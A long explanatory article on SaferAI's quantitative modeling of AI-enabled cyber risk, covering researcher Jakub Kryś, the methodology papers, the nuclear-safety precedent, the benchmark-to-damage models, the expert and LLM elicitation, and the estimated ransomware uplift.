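# Jakub Kryś's cyber risk modeling and SaferAI's program for measuring AI risk

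## Jakub Kryś, SaferAI and the case for putting numbers on AI risk

Jakub Kryś is a research scientist at SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France that works on how companies and governments manage the risks of advanced AI. He is on a team that tries to estimate how much AI could add to the damage from cyberattacks, in dollars per year. The team uses risk modeling, a technique engineers have long used for nuclear plants and aircraft. The modeler writes down the steps by which a source of danger could lead to harm, then puts a number and a margin of uncertainty on each step. AI companies mostly test what a new model can do instead, and add safeguards if it can do something dangerous. SaferAI's researchers think this leaves out the quantity that matters, which is how much harm to expect.

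### The papers and who wrote them

SaferAI set out its approach in three companion papers in December 2025. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, make the general case for modeling risk. They review the techniques of older industries and compare practice in five of them: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn that case into a six-step procedure meant for several kinds of AI risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then apply the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. (The methodology paper cites this cyber report as the work of Barrett and colleagues, so readers may meet it under either name.)

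Of the three papers, Kryś signed only the cyber report, where he is listed fifth of 20 authors. The list includes SaferAI staff and people at the think tank RAND, the network equipment company Cisco, the Harvard Kennedy School and the Alan Turing Institute in London. He also did not sign the paper by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) that rates AI companies' safety policies. All eight people who wrote the methodology paper also signed the cyber report. Kryś is the only SaferAI author who joined just for the application, so credit for the general method belongs to his colleagues.

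He seems to have come to AI from theoretical particle physics, though this is inferred from a matching name, which is uncommon. A Jakub Kryś, then at the universities of Turin and Durham, wrote a paper with three colleagues on particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (Badger, Hartanto and colleagues, 2022). They calculated, for the first time, a set of fine quantum corrections that physicists need to predict how often colliding protons produce a W boson, a photon and a jet of other particles. *Techniques for high-multiplicity scattering amplitudes and applications to precision collider physics* (Krys, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Durham, covers that process and two others.

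His early writing on AI is informal. On the forum LessWrong, under the name jakub_krys, he posted about bias and sycophancy in language models and about whether countries should share AI's power and benefits. One comment there concerns a problem that also arises in the cyber models, which is how much one can infer from a test score. OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 11% on 290 private questions from FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, and 40% on ten public ones, while OpenAI had reported 32% on an earlier set of 180. Kryś asked whether ten questions were too few, or whether the earlier set had been harder.

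The cyber report remains his main publication on AI. He has also explained its method to wider audiences and defended it against critics. For BlueDot Impact's online event *Inside SaferAI*, the organizers gave Kryś the part on translating AI capabilities into estimates of real-world harm. Henry Papadatos, SaferAI's executive director, took the part on the organization.

### SaferAI

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI and now sits on its board, according to the OECD's *Siméon Campos* page. TIME reported that SaferAI's main funders in autumn 2024 were the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The organization's central office is in Paris.

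BlueDot Impact divides SaferAI's work into four streams. The first is risk modeling. In the second, SaferAI rates the safety policies of companies that build the most capable models and advises some of these companies on putting their policies into practice. The third is technical standards, where its people help lead the drafting of one European and one international standard. The fourth is policy work on EU rules and with the OECD, the G7, and middle powers.

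In an undated job advertisement, *Research Scientist*, SaferAI also says that it co-drafted the risk management policy of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and that it supports several government AI safety institutes in modeling cyber risk. These are a lot of roles for a small nonprofit, and they conflict somewhat. SaferAI both advises AI companies and grades them, so it has to persuade outsiders that the advice does not bias the grades. But the mix of roles also explains why SaferAI cares about modeling. A standard or a rating needs some account of what good risk management would measure, and SaferAI says it found risk modeling to be a blind spot in the industry while developing its ratings.

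### What capability thresholds leave unmeasured

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks from their models. Under most of these frameworks, a company applies a certain set of safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability. For example, a model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021.

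SaferAI's researchers object that people can read a word like "meaningful" in different ways, and that a company can revise such a line internally once it becomes inconvenient. Their main objection would remain even if the wording were sharper. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues argue that unless someone measures the risk itself, nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is enough. Testing abilities one at a time also misses their combined effect. A model might write passable malware and phishing emails, neither good enough to worry anyone, and still be of real use to a criminal who needs both. The damage also depends on things that tests of the model don't measure, such as who the attackers are, how often they try and how well their targets defend themselves.

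Touzet and colleagues define a *hazard* as a source of risk, such as a model's ability to find flaws in software, and a *harm* as a bad outcome that actually occurs, such as a hospital paying a ransom to get its records back. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. By these definitions, a capability is a hazard, and a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. The *baseline* is the estimated risk when attackers get little or no help from AI, and *uplift* is the change from that baseline once they use it.

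Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. That makes ten successful attacks and $10 million in damage a year. Now the groups get an AI model that lets them attempt eight attacks each and succeed 3% of the time. Expected damage rises to $24 million, an uplift of 2.4 times. The developer responds by banning suspicious accounts, which reduces attempts to six per group and damage to $18 million. The bans have removed $6 million of the $14 million that AI added, and a regulator can ask whether the remaining $8 million is tolerable. A capability test does not measure this damage, so the model would score the same before and after the bans.

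The example works neatly because every number in it is given. In practice, nobody can look up how many groups will attack next year or how often they will succeed with a better model, so somebody has to make a judgment. Capability tests have an advantage here because a company can run them before release and get an answer. Touzet and colleagues accept that quantitative estimates are not necessarily more accurate than qualitative ones, and they warn against trusting a figure because it looks precise.

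SaferAI argues that putting numbers on risk gives people a better chance of finding out that they were wrong. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damages. If the yearly figures then show no effect, reviewers know that something in the model needs fixing. A prediction that damages will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any outcome. This argument seems right, but it depends on someone collecting harm figures good enough to test the prediction, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on harm directly traceable to AI are scarce. Numbers are also useful without such data, because two experts who disagree about a total can go through the model step by step and find the estimate they disagree about.

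### The reactor study of 1975

SaferAI takes its precedent from nuclear power. American regulators at first argued for the safety of reactors without using probabilities. They claimed that physical barriers would contain the radioactive material even in the worst accident, with effectively no consequences for the public. In 1966 experts recognized that a melting core in a large reactor could breach those barriers. From then on, regulators had to argue that such an accident was possible but sufficiently improbable, which required them to estimate its probability.

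The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a risk assessment of nuclear power plants, known as WASH-1400, in 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, treated two reactors as representative and traced possible accidents through them with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a first failure and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree traces a system's failure back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. By combining failure rates for individual parts, the team estimated roughly one core melt for every 20,000 years that a reactor runs. It also estimated the deaths and damage that could follow.

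At the start, one technical adviser had questioned whether anyone should attempt such a study before knowing how to do it, and many critics of the result shared that doubt. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis said it thought the basic method was sound but concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The group also found that the summary described the report poorly and was easy to misuse. In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

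Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency supply. WASH-1400 had pointed to accidents of this sort. Regulators had concentrated on dramatic failures such as the rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine upsets and human error contributed more to the danger.

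The study's ranking of the routes to an accident held up, but the Commission disowned its estimate of total risk. This is a fair but modest precedent for what SaferAI is attempting. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using the cyber report's exact figures for decisions, and offer its comparisons within and between models as a proof of concept. Reactors were also easier to model in one respect, because engineers had failure records for valves and pumps, while nobody has such records for criminals using next year's AI.

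Regulators did eventually make numbers part of how they define safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a benchmark of less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. In aviation, as Murray and colleagues note in the methodology paper, the US regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But all five industries that Touzet and colleagues compared also demand firm guarantees that certain unacceptable events will not happen. Engineers can give such guarantees because they designed the system from parts they understand. Developers of current AI models cannot, because they only partly understand the inner workings of the models that training produces. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI whose safety people can verify, alongside risk modeling, which they do not expect to be enough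 on its own.

### Beyond cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues designed the procedure in the methodology paper for all the systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They do not claim that it suits diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labor market disruption. They began with cyber because AI is already raising the risk there and because cyber harm is relatively easy to quantify, with losses measured in dollars.

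SaferAI's next subject is CBRN risk, which it is working on for the European Commission's AI Office. The office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, has hired a consortium to study how AI could help people produce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity group in the consortium, announced the award in February. According to the announcement *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the AI Office will receive threat models, benchmarks for the scenarios in those threat models, and assessments of leading AI models. SaferAI will build the risk models, monitor new AI releases and emerging threats, and brief the AI Office, according to its job advertisement. The new hire would also link benchmark scores to real-world CBRN quantities, as the cyber models do for cyber risk.

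The evidence will be different, though. Harm might be measured in casualties instead of dollars, and there are few past attacks to learn from. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues write that even the lack of biological attacks in recent years is somewhat useful, because it puts an upper limit on how large the risk can have been so far. But that limit applies to past risk and is little help in predicting what a more capable model would change. Since December 2025, SaferAI and its partners have made public the contract and the hiring for it, but the numbers they have published still concern cyberattacks.

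SaferAI originally planned to apply the same method to loss of control later. In a 2026 exchange with a critic, Kryś wrote that the team is instead taking a very different, more qualitative approach, and he agreed that this danger does not resemble the nuclear case. A likely reason for the change is that the cyber method starts from attackers who already exist and estimates how much better they would do with AI. Loss of control has no such attackers to count, and its baseline, the harm that AI systems would do in a world without AI, is zero.

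## How the cyber models turn benchmark scores into estimated damage

Each cyber model covers one kind of attack and estimates how much damage such attacks would do in a year if the attackers had an AI of a given ability. The team builds a model in six steps. They choose an attack, split it into risk factors, estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, pick a benchmark to measure AI ability, ask experts how the factors would change as AI gets better at that benchmark, and combine the answers. They can use cybercrime data to estimate the factors without useful AI, but no such data connect benchmark scores to crime, so they rely on expert judgment for that link.

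### Nine attacks

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues define an attack by its attacker, target and method. Their example categories for cyber allow 560 combinations. They narrowed these to nine by favoring attacks that have been common in the past and dropping near-duplicates and unrealistic cases, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also dropped attacks where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. This selection makes the nine unrepresentative of cybercrime, so an average over them would probably overstate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

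The models use RAND's operational capacity (OC) scale to grade attackers. OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, OC2 is one to three people with about $10,000, and OC3 is a group of about ten professionals with up to $1 million. OC4 covers leading cyber-capable institutions, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Method |
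|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Smaller firms, regional banks | Alter a real invoice so that the payment goes to the attacker |
| Data breach | OC2 | Clinics, law firms, schools | Log in with purchased passwords, copy data, threaten to publish it |
| Access broker | OC2 | Small and medium firms | Steal passwords with phishing emails and sell them to other criminals |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Flood a service with traffic, sometimes for ransom |
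| Ransomware, small company | OC3 | Firms with $10–50 million revenue | Break in through a web application, steal data and encrypt systems |
| Ransomware, large company | OC3 | Firms with $250 million–$1 billion revenue | Same |
| Sabotage, small infrastructure | OC4 | Regional electric utility | Move from office network to control systems and cut power |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure | OC4 | Multi-state electric utility | Same |
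| Espionage | OC5 | Large weapons and aerospace contractor | Steal designs using malware that keeps rewriting itself |

Murray and colleagues paired the two ransomware scenarios and the two sabotage scenarios to see whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger and better-defended victims.

### Splitting an attack into risk factors

Every scenario has the same four risk factors, and multiplying them gives the expected damage:

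> annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × damage per success

The terms in brackets are the chances of completing each step of the attack, and their product is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

AI can change all four at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. That is 50 successful attacks and $10 million of damage a year. With AI, 120 attackers make 12 attempts each, 8% of attempts succeed, and each success does $220,000 of damage. The yearly total rises to about $25.3 million, an uplift of about 2.5, although the largest of the four changes, the rise in the success rate, is only a factor of 1.6.

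The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines on a network. Murray and colleagues considered mapping every route through one typical network, but decided against it because one network would not represent the rest, such detailed data are sparse, and experts would have had too many questions to answer.

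A model includes a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. The model of ransomware against small companies excludes persistence (keeping access to a system after a restart or a password change) because attackers who finish quickly can do without it. It also excludes credential access (stealing passwords), which is useful but not strictly necessary and overlaps with gaining administrator rights. Evading defenses is necessary, but attackers have to do it throughout the attack, so the other steps' chances of success already account for it.

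The model keeps reconnaissance and tool preparation as steps but gives them a 100% chance of success. An attacker who fails at either never launches an attempt, so the model accounts for these failures through a lower number of attempts. If AI improves the preparation, experts are supposed to reflect this in the chances of success for later steps.

Each chance is conditional on the attacker having completed the step before, so the chances can be multiplied even though the steps are related. This method assumes that an attacker either completes a step or fails, and that one failure ends the attack. But a real attacker might encrypt half of a company's files and still get paid.

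When a tactic has several methods and AI might help with some more than others, Murray and colleagues can split the tactic further. If the attacker needs all the methods to work, the overall chance of success is the product of the methods' individual chances. If one is enough and the attacker can try them all, two independent methods with chances of 40% and 50% give a 70% chance of success, since both fail only 30% of the time.

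### The baseline for ransomware against small companies

For the baseline, an AI counts as no real help if it cannot solve the study's easiest benchmark task. Murray and colleagues draw on police and government reports, security companies' statistics and past cases, mostly from the two or three years before the study. A cybersecurity expert then reviews each risk model.

They publish one baseline in full, for ransomware against small companies. The low and high values are 5th and 95th percentiles.

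| Risk factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers (groups of about ten people) | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Initial access: get into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Execution: run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Privilege escalation: gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Discovery: find valuable systems and data | 70% | 85% | 95% |
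| Lateral movement: spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collection: gather files worth stealing | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Command and control: keep contact with the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Exfiltration: get the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Impact: encrypt the victim's systems | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

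Multiplying the most likely probabilities gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. Ten groups making 200 attempts each per year would then succeed 128 times. At roughly $0.8 million per success, the annual damage would be about $102 million. The ransom figure is an average over all victims, including those who don't pay. About 30% pay, and the assumed mean payment is $550,000.

The number of attackers is a single row, but it combines several estimates. Murray and colleagues start from about 700 affiliates, criminals who rent ransomware from its developers and carry out the attacks. They assume that around 200 of these are ten-person groups, that 40% of the groups target companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remaining groups break in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups. Every percentage has some source or argument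 behind it, but the sources often measure something slightly different. For example, the 29% is a share of ransomware incidents, but Murray and colleagues use it as a share of criminal groups.

They estimated the number of attempts per group in three ways: 150 from how much work ten people can do, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from how often a group would need a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the workload figure. The two higher figures assume that about 10% of attempts succeed. At the 6.4% success rate the model ends up with, they would be roughly 550 and 625, so they support the choice of 200 less than they seem to, though it may still be right.

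The reviewers at least seem to read closely. Murray and colleagues report in the methodology paper that they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to an expert, who objected to all three. But they describe testing only one reviewer on one model, and planted errors are easier to catch than an honest estimate that is off by half.

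### From benchmark tasks to a scale of AI ability

The next step needs a measurement of AI that can stand in for its usefulness to criminals, which SaferAI calls a key risk indicator. The most direct evidence would come from uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI. But these studies are expensive, and each one tests a particular AI model that may soon be obsolete. Benchmarks are cheap, and anyone can run them again on the next model.

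Murray and colleagues looked at 24 cybersecurity benchmarks. They wanted one that current models were far from completing, that researchers took seriously, and whose tasks resembled real attacks. They also wanted fixed scoring, so that the same result would always mean the same thing, and tasks that could be put in order of difficulty. Most candidates failed because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model grade the answers. The team chose two:

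- **Cybench** has 40 "capture the flag" tasks from hacking competitions, in which players break through a deliberately weak piece of software to retrieve a hidden text. It records how long the fastest human team took on each task, and this gives a ready-made measure of difficulty.
- **BountyBench** has 40 real flaws for which companies paid outside researchers a reward. An AI agent has to find, exploit or repair them. It is closer to actual break-ins but has no reliable measure of difficulty.

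The team had a language model rank the BountyBench tasks by difficulty in four ways: scoring each task, estimating how long a human would need, repeatedly picking the easiest remaining task, and repeatedly picking the hardest. They merged the four lists by Borda count, a voting method that awards points for each place in a list, and checked part of the result against an expert's ranking.

The models then match each risk factor to one of the two benchmarks. BountyBench informs the estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts, and early steps such as initial access. Cybench informs those for lateral movement, encryption, and the cost of recovery. Some pairings are weak. Cybench also informs the estimate of ransom size, on the grounds that its cryptography tasks reflect how well an attacker can encrypt files, but Murray and colleagues say that ransom size probably has little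 to do with either benchmark.

Ranking a benchmark's tasks by difficulty gives a scale on which an AI's level is the hardest task it can solve. Real AI systems don't fit this scale exactly, because they fail some easy tasks and solve some harder ones. The best BountyBench result the team knew of came from OpenAI's Codex agent, which had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47 tasks. Those ranks add up to 113. Adding all the ranks from the easiest task up (1 + 2 + 3 and so on) gives 105 at task 14 and passes 113 at task 15, so the team placed the agent at task 14. This treats the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and no others, although it had found three harder ones.

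This placement and Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on Cybench define the late-2025 level in the models. For the saturated level, the team assumes an AI that reliably solves even the hardest tasks they selected.

### What experts had to estimate

Experts then judge what each level would mean for crime. They assume that a given task is the hardest one an AI can solve and that attackers have full access to that AI, and they estimate the value of a particular risk factor. "Can solve" means that the AI succeeds more than nine times out of ten, and it can also do everything easier. Experts should consider what else such an AI could probably do, since few attackers need to solve that exact task.

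Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each risk factor and task, experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, their confidence that the truth lay in between, and their reasons. They first did this alone. Experienced forecasters then led an online discussion of their differences, and afterwards everyone estimated again. This is a modified Delphi study, which doesn't require the experts to agree.

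The discussion showed why experts disagreed about the number of attackers. Some argued that the barrier to entering the ransomware business is getting accepted by an established operation, rather than technical skill. LockBit, once the largest such operation, asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought people could start on their own with old, freely available ransomware code. If the first group is right, even AI that codes very well would add few attackers.

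With ten risk factors and five tasks, each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, even after the team skipped every step whose baseline chance was already 85% or more. A study like this takes weeks or months, so the team ran it only for ransomware against small companies.

For the other eight scenarios, they used LLM estimators, prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, including a malware analyst, a threat intelligence analyst and a network defender who tends to doubt attackers' abilities. In each role, the model worked out what a benchmark task requires, gave a first estimate, reassessed its confidence and then gave a final estimate. There was no group discussion, because a second round had made little difference in early trials. One human expert checked all the results for implausible values. The LLM estimators also answered the questions about small-company ransomware,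 so their estimates can be compared with those of the nine people.

### The March 2025 pilot

SaferAI had tried this kind of question on a small scale before Kryś's involvement. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked about a single risk factor, the chance that a criminal group that had tricked its way into a large company by email would succeed in developing and deploying malware. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated this chance at 25% without AI.

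The experts met online for two hours, split into two panels. They saw five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty, from one that the fastest human team had solved in seven minutes to one that took five and a half hours. They spent 15 minutes on each task, half on reading and making a first estimate and half on discussing and revising it. Seven people answered throughout, but the team excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question.

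The overall estimate was that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. The last range is wide largely because the panels disagreed. For the hardest task, the three remaining members of panel A estimated 70%, 70% and 75%, while both remaining members of panel B estimated 38%.

Panel A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that solves such hard problems would help them a lot. Panel B thought that competition puzzles are too tidy to be very informative, because writing malware that works inside a real company means handling many connected problems at once. It also thought that few people know how to get the best out of an AI while doing this. Panel A's answers nearly triple the baseline chance, while panel B's raise it by half, and this difference carries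 over in full to the damage estimate because all the risk factors multiply.

The five experts' answers split three to two, but they may be closer to two independent opinions than five, because people talked only within their own panel. Murray and colleagues report that each panel converged on its own line of reasoning. One member of panel B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

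The pilot improved the later study. Pilot participants had asked how well the victim defends itself and how skilled the criminals are, and the cyber report specifies both in detail. The later study's nine experts also had far more time and discussed their estimates together. The pilot could not settle whether success at solving such puzzles is good evidence about real attacks, and the cyber models still rely on the assumption that it is.

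### Combining the answers

The final step is to put the estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram of quantities with arrows showing which depend on which. In this network, the arrows run from the benchmark level to the risk factors, and from the risk factors to total damage. Users can set the benchmark level to get the corresponding damage estimate.

The team calculates that estimate as a range of possible values, using Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws a random value for each risk factor from the range an expert considered plausible, picking likelier values more often, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times (100,000 for the published LLM estimates) to show how likely different totals are. Multiplying everyone's best guesses would be misleading when ranges are lopsided. For example, the baseline number of attackers is most likely ten but could be anywhere from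 one to 40. Even if those were the outer limits, the formula that Murray and colleagues use would put the average at 13.5.

In each round, all the values come from the same expert, because someone who expects AI to help with one step often expects it to help with others. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attempts and the success rate, and another expects no change in either. They predict uplifts of 4 and 1, which average 2.5. Mixing their answers at random would add combinations that neither believes in and lower the average to 2.25. More importantly, it would make extreme outcomes look rarer than the experts' own views imply.

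### Dividing the uplift among the risk factors

Which risk factor adds the most dollars to the total depends on the order of the changes. In the invented example, raising the success rate from 5% to 8% adds $6 million if it happens first, but about $9.5 million if it happens after the other changes.

Murray and colleagues deal with this by using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among those who contributed to it. It averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. They apply it to logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so each factor contributes the same amount in any order and its share depends only on the logarithm of its own increase:

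| Risk factor | Increase | Logarithm | Share of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1.2 times | 0.18 | about 20% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.2 times | 0.18 | about 20% |
| Chance of success | 1.6 times | 0.47 | about 51% |
| Damage per success | 1.1 times | 0.10 | about 10% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

The same calculation can divide the change in the success rate among the tactics, which would show defenders where AI helps attackers most. When a factor falls, as happens in several of the nine scenarios, the team gives it a negative share and scales the shares so that their absolute values add up to 100%. If AI doubled the number of attempts but halved the success rate, the shares would be 50% and −50%, although expected damage had not changed.

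## What the models estimated and how well the estimates stand up

With AI at the late-2025 level, estimated damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose again at the saturated level. The LLM estimators produced all nine results. Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and warn against basing decisions on any of the exact figures.

### Which attacks gained the most

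Phishing by amateurs showed the largest uplift at the late-2025 level. The LLM estimators reasoned that AI can already write convincing personal emails and research the recipients. This is plausible, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests it. Both benchmarks measure how well an AI breaks software, so the study's largest result depends on a language model's guess about how much an AI with those scores could help amateurs with phishing.

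The attackers' skill did not predict the uplift, and no single risk factor was the main contributor in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. According to the estimators, this is because more attacks attract more police attention and need more infrastructure. At the late-2025 level, the chance of success rose in every scenario except data breach and espionage.

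Five tactics most affected the chance of success: initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact. This list partly reflects which questions the team asked. They skipped steps that already had a high baseline chance of success, so those steps could hardly show any uplift.

The paired scenarios gave little sign that AI lets ransomware groups move up to bigger victims. The estimated number of groups attacking small companies grew with better AI, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. The results for sabotage were mixed. At the saturated level, more attackers targeted the large utility, but successful attacks on it increased less than those on the small one.

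### The two scenarios where damage fell

Estimated damage at the late-2025 level fell below the baseline for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The LLM estimators often wrote that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and several small reductions multiply into a large one. Their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

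The number of attackers in the small-company ransomware baseline illustrates the second effect. Its most likely value is ten, but its lopsided range raises the average to about 13.5. Suppose an estimator thinks AI changes nothing and answers "ten, between five and 15". The average still drops to ten, a fall of 26%. If the same thing happens to two risk factors, estimated damage falls by 45%.

So the two decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders anyone. Attackers can stop using a tool they find unhelpful, which should keep the damage from falling far below the baseline. The same effect probably lowers estimates in other scenarios. Murray and colleagues suspect it explains why some individual risk factors fell in the data breach, access broker and denial-of-service models, where increases in other factors outweighed the decreases. The comparison would be cleaner if the same estimators also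 produced the baseline.

### What the nine experts expected

In the ransomware scenario that people estimated, damage and uncertainty grew with AI ability, and damage was more sensitive to BountyBench scores than to Cybench scores. Murray and colleagues suggest that BountyBench may be more relevant to real attacks, or that the five BountyBench tasks they showed people covered a wider range of difficulty. The difference may also come partly from how they paired benchmarks with risk factors. They used BountyBench to estimate the numbers of attackers and attempts, which have no upper limit, and Cybench to estimate the chance of success at several steps, which cannot exceed 100%.

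SaferAI also used this scenario to look for bottlenecks, the steps where attackers fail most often. It took the negative logarithm of each step's chance of success and divided it by the total for all steps, so that harder steps get larger shares. Without AI, privilege escalation was a bigger bottleneck than lateral movement, but the order reversed at the late-2025 level. Initial access was the second-largest bottleneck in both cases but mattered less at the saturated level.

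The reversal is less certain than it sounds. At the most likely baseline values, lateral movement (65%) is already harder than privilege escalation (70%), with shares of about 16% and 13%. SaferAI's analysis ranks privilege escalation as harder, presumably because its range reaches down to 25%, which lowers its average. A difference of a few percentage points is not enough reason for a defender to move money from one step to the other. The broader finding that AI may ease some bottlenecks before others is more useful.

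The experts treated the task differently. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline for a risk factor that AI was supposed to raise. Another gave the same answer for every task on a benchmark, regardless of difficulty. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's gave wider ranges, as they might if they knew they were outliers. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts.

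### People and language models on the same questions

For ransomware attacks on small companies, the LLM estimators' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the human ones. Human estimates of total uplift could be more than ten times as large as the LLM estimates.

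Because the total is the product of the individual estimates, LLM estimators can agree well with humans on most questions and still reach a very different total. If they put both the number of attackers and the number of attempts 70% below the human figures, their total would be 9% of the human total, even if all their other answers were identical.

The human average also depends heavily on extreme outcomes. It lies above the middle half of the simulated results, so at least three quarters of the simulations produced less damage than the average. A few very high estimates can raise the average this much. Those estimates may be right, since cyberattacks occasionally cause enormous losses, but the resulting average is a poor guide to the damage in a typical year.

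These are the LLM estimators' most likely values for the risk factors that AI could change, leaving out the number of attempts:

| Risk factor | Baseline | Late-2025 level | Saturated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |
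| Victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Multiplying the most likely values for all the steps gives about a 6% chance of success at the baseline, 11% at the late-2025 level and 14% at the saturated level. No single step's change looks large, but together the changes more than double the chance between the baseline and the saturated level.

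The small drops in the last column may be noise. But Murray and colleagues found cases where the LLM estimators predicted less uplift from a harder task than from an easier one. This contradicts the estimators' instructions, which were to assume the AI could also do every easier task. The estimates may have depended on how relevant a task looked, or the difficulty ranking may be wrong.

The comparison at the late-2025 level is also slightly uneven. People saw only five of the ten tasks from each benchmark, so the team represented late-2025 AI with the 11th-easiest Cybench task in the human model and the 19th-easiest in the LLM model. People expected more uplift than LLMs did, even though their task implied a less capable AI. On BountyBench, the human model may instead have used too hard a task. The AI had supposedly reached task 14, but Murray and colleagues rank the human model's task 13th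 in one place and 16th in another.

### A re-run with other language models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) put the ransomware questions to two new panels, one running on GPT-5.1 and one on Claude Opus 4.1. Each panel had five expert roles and gave two rounds of estimates, and a language model summarized the disagreements between rounds. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report, so this check is not fully independent.

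Lorenz and Fritz first tested such panels on something verifiable. They hid one AI agent's benchmark score and asked a panel to estimate it from other agents' scores and descriptions. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, the two models' average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, against 12 to 20 points for guessing the average. Predictions became much worse when they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels had relied on prior information about them. The panels' stated ranges were less reliable, and across the five models tested they contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

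Predicting one score from similar scores is much easier than predicting crime from scores, so passing this test is only a minimum requirement. For the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz could compare the panels only with the nine human experts. The panels' probabilities were again close to the experts', but their ransom estimates started far below the experts' estimates.

The cause was the wording. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average, and the question asked for the average ransom over all successful attacks. Human experts started from $550,000, but in each LLM panel, four of the five roles multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz made clear that they wanted the amount paid by those who pay, every estimate for the easiest task came within 6% of $550,000.

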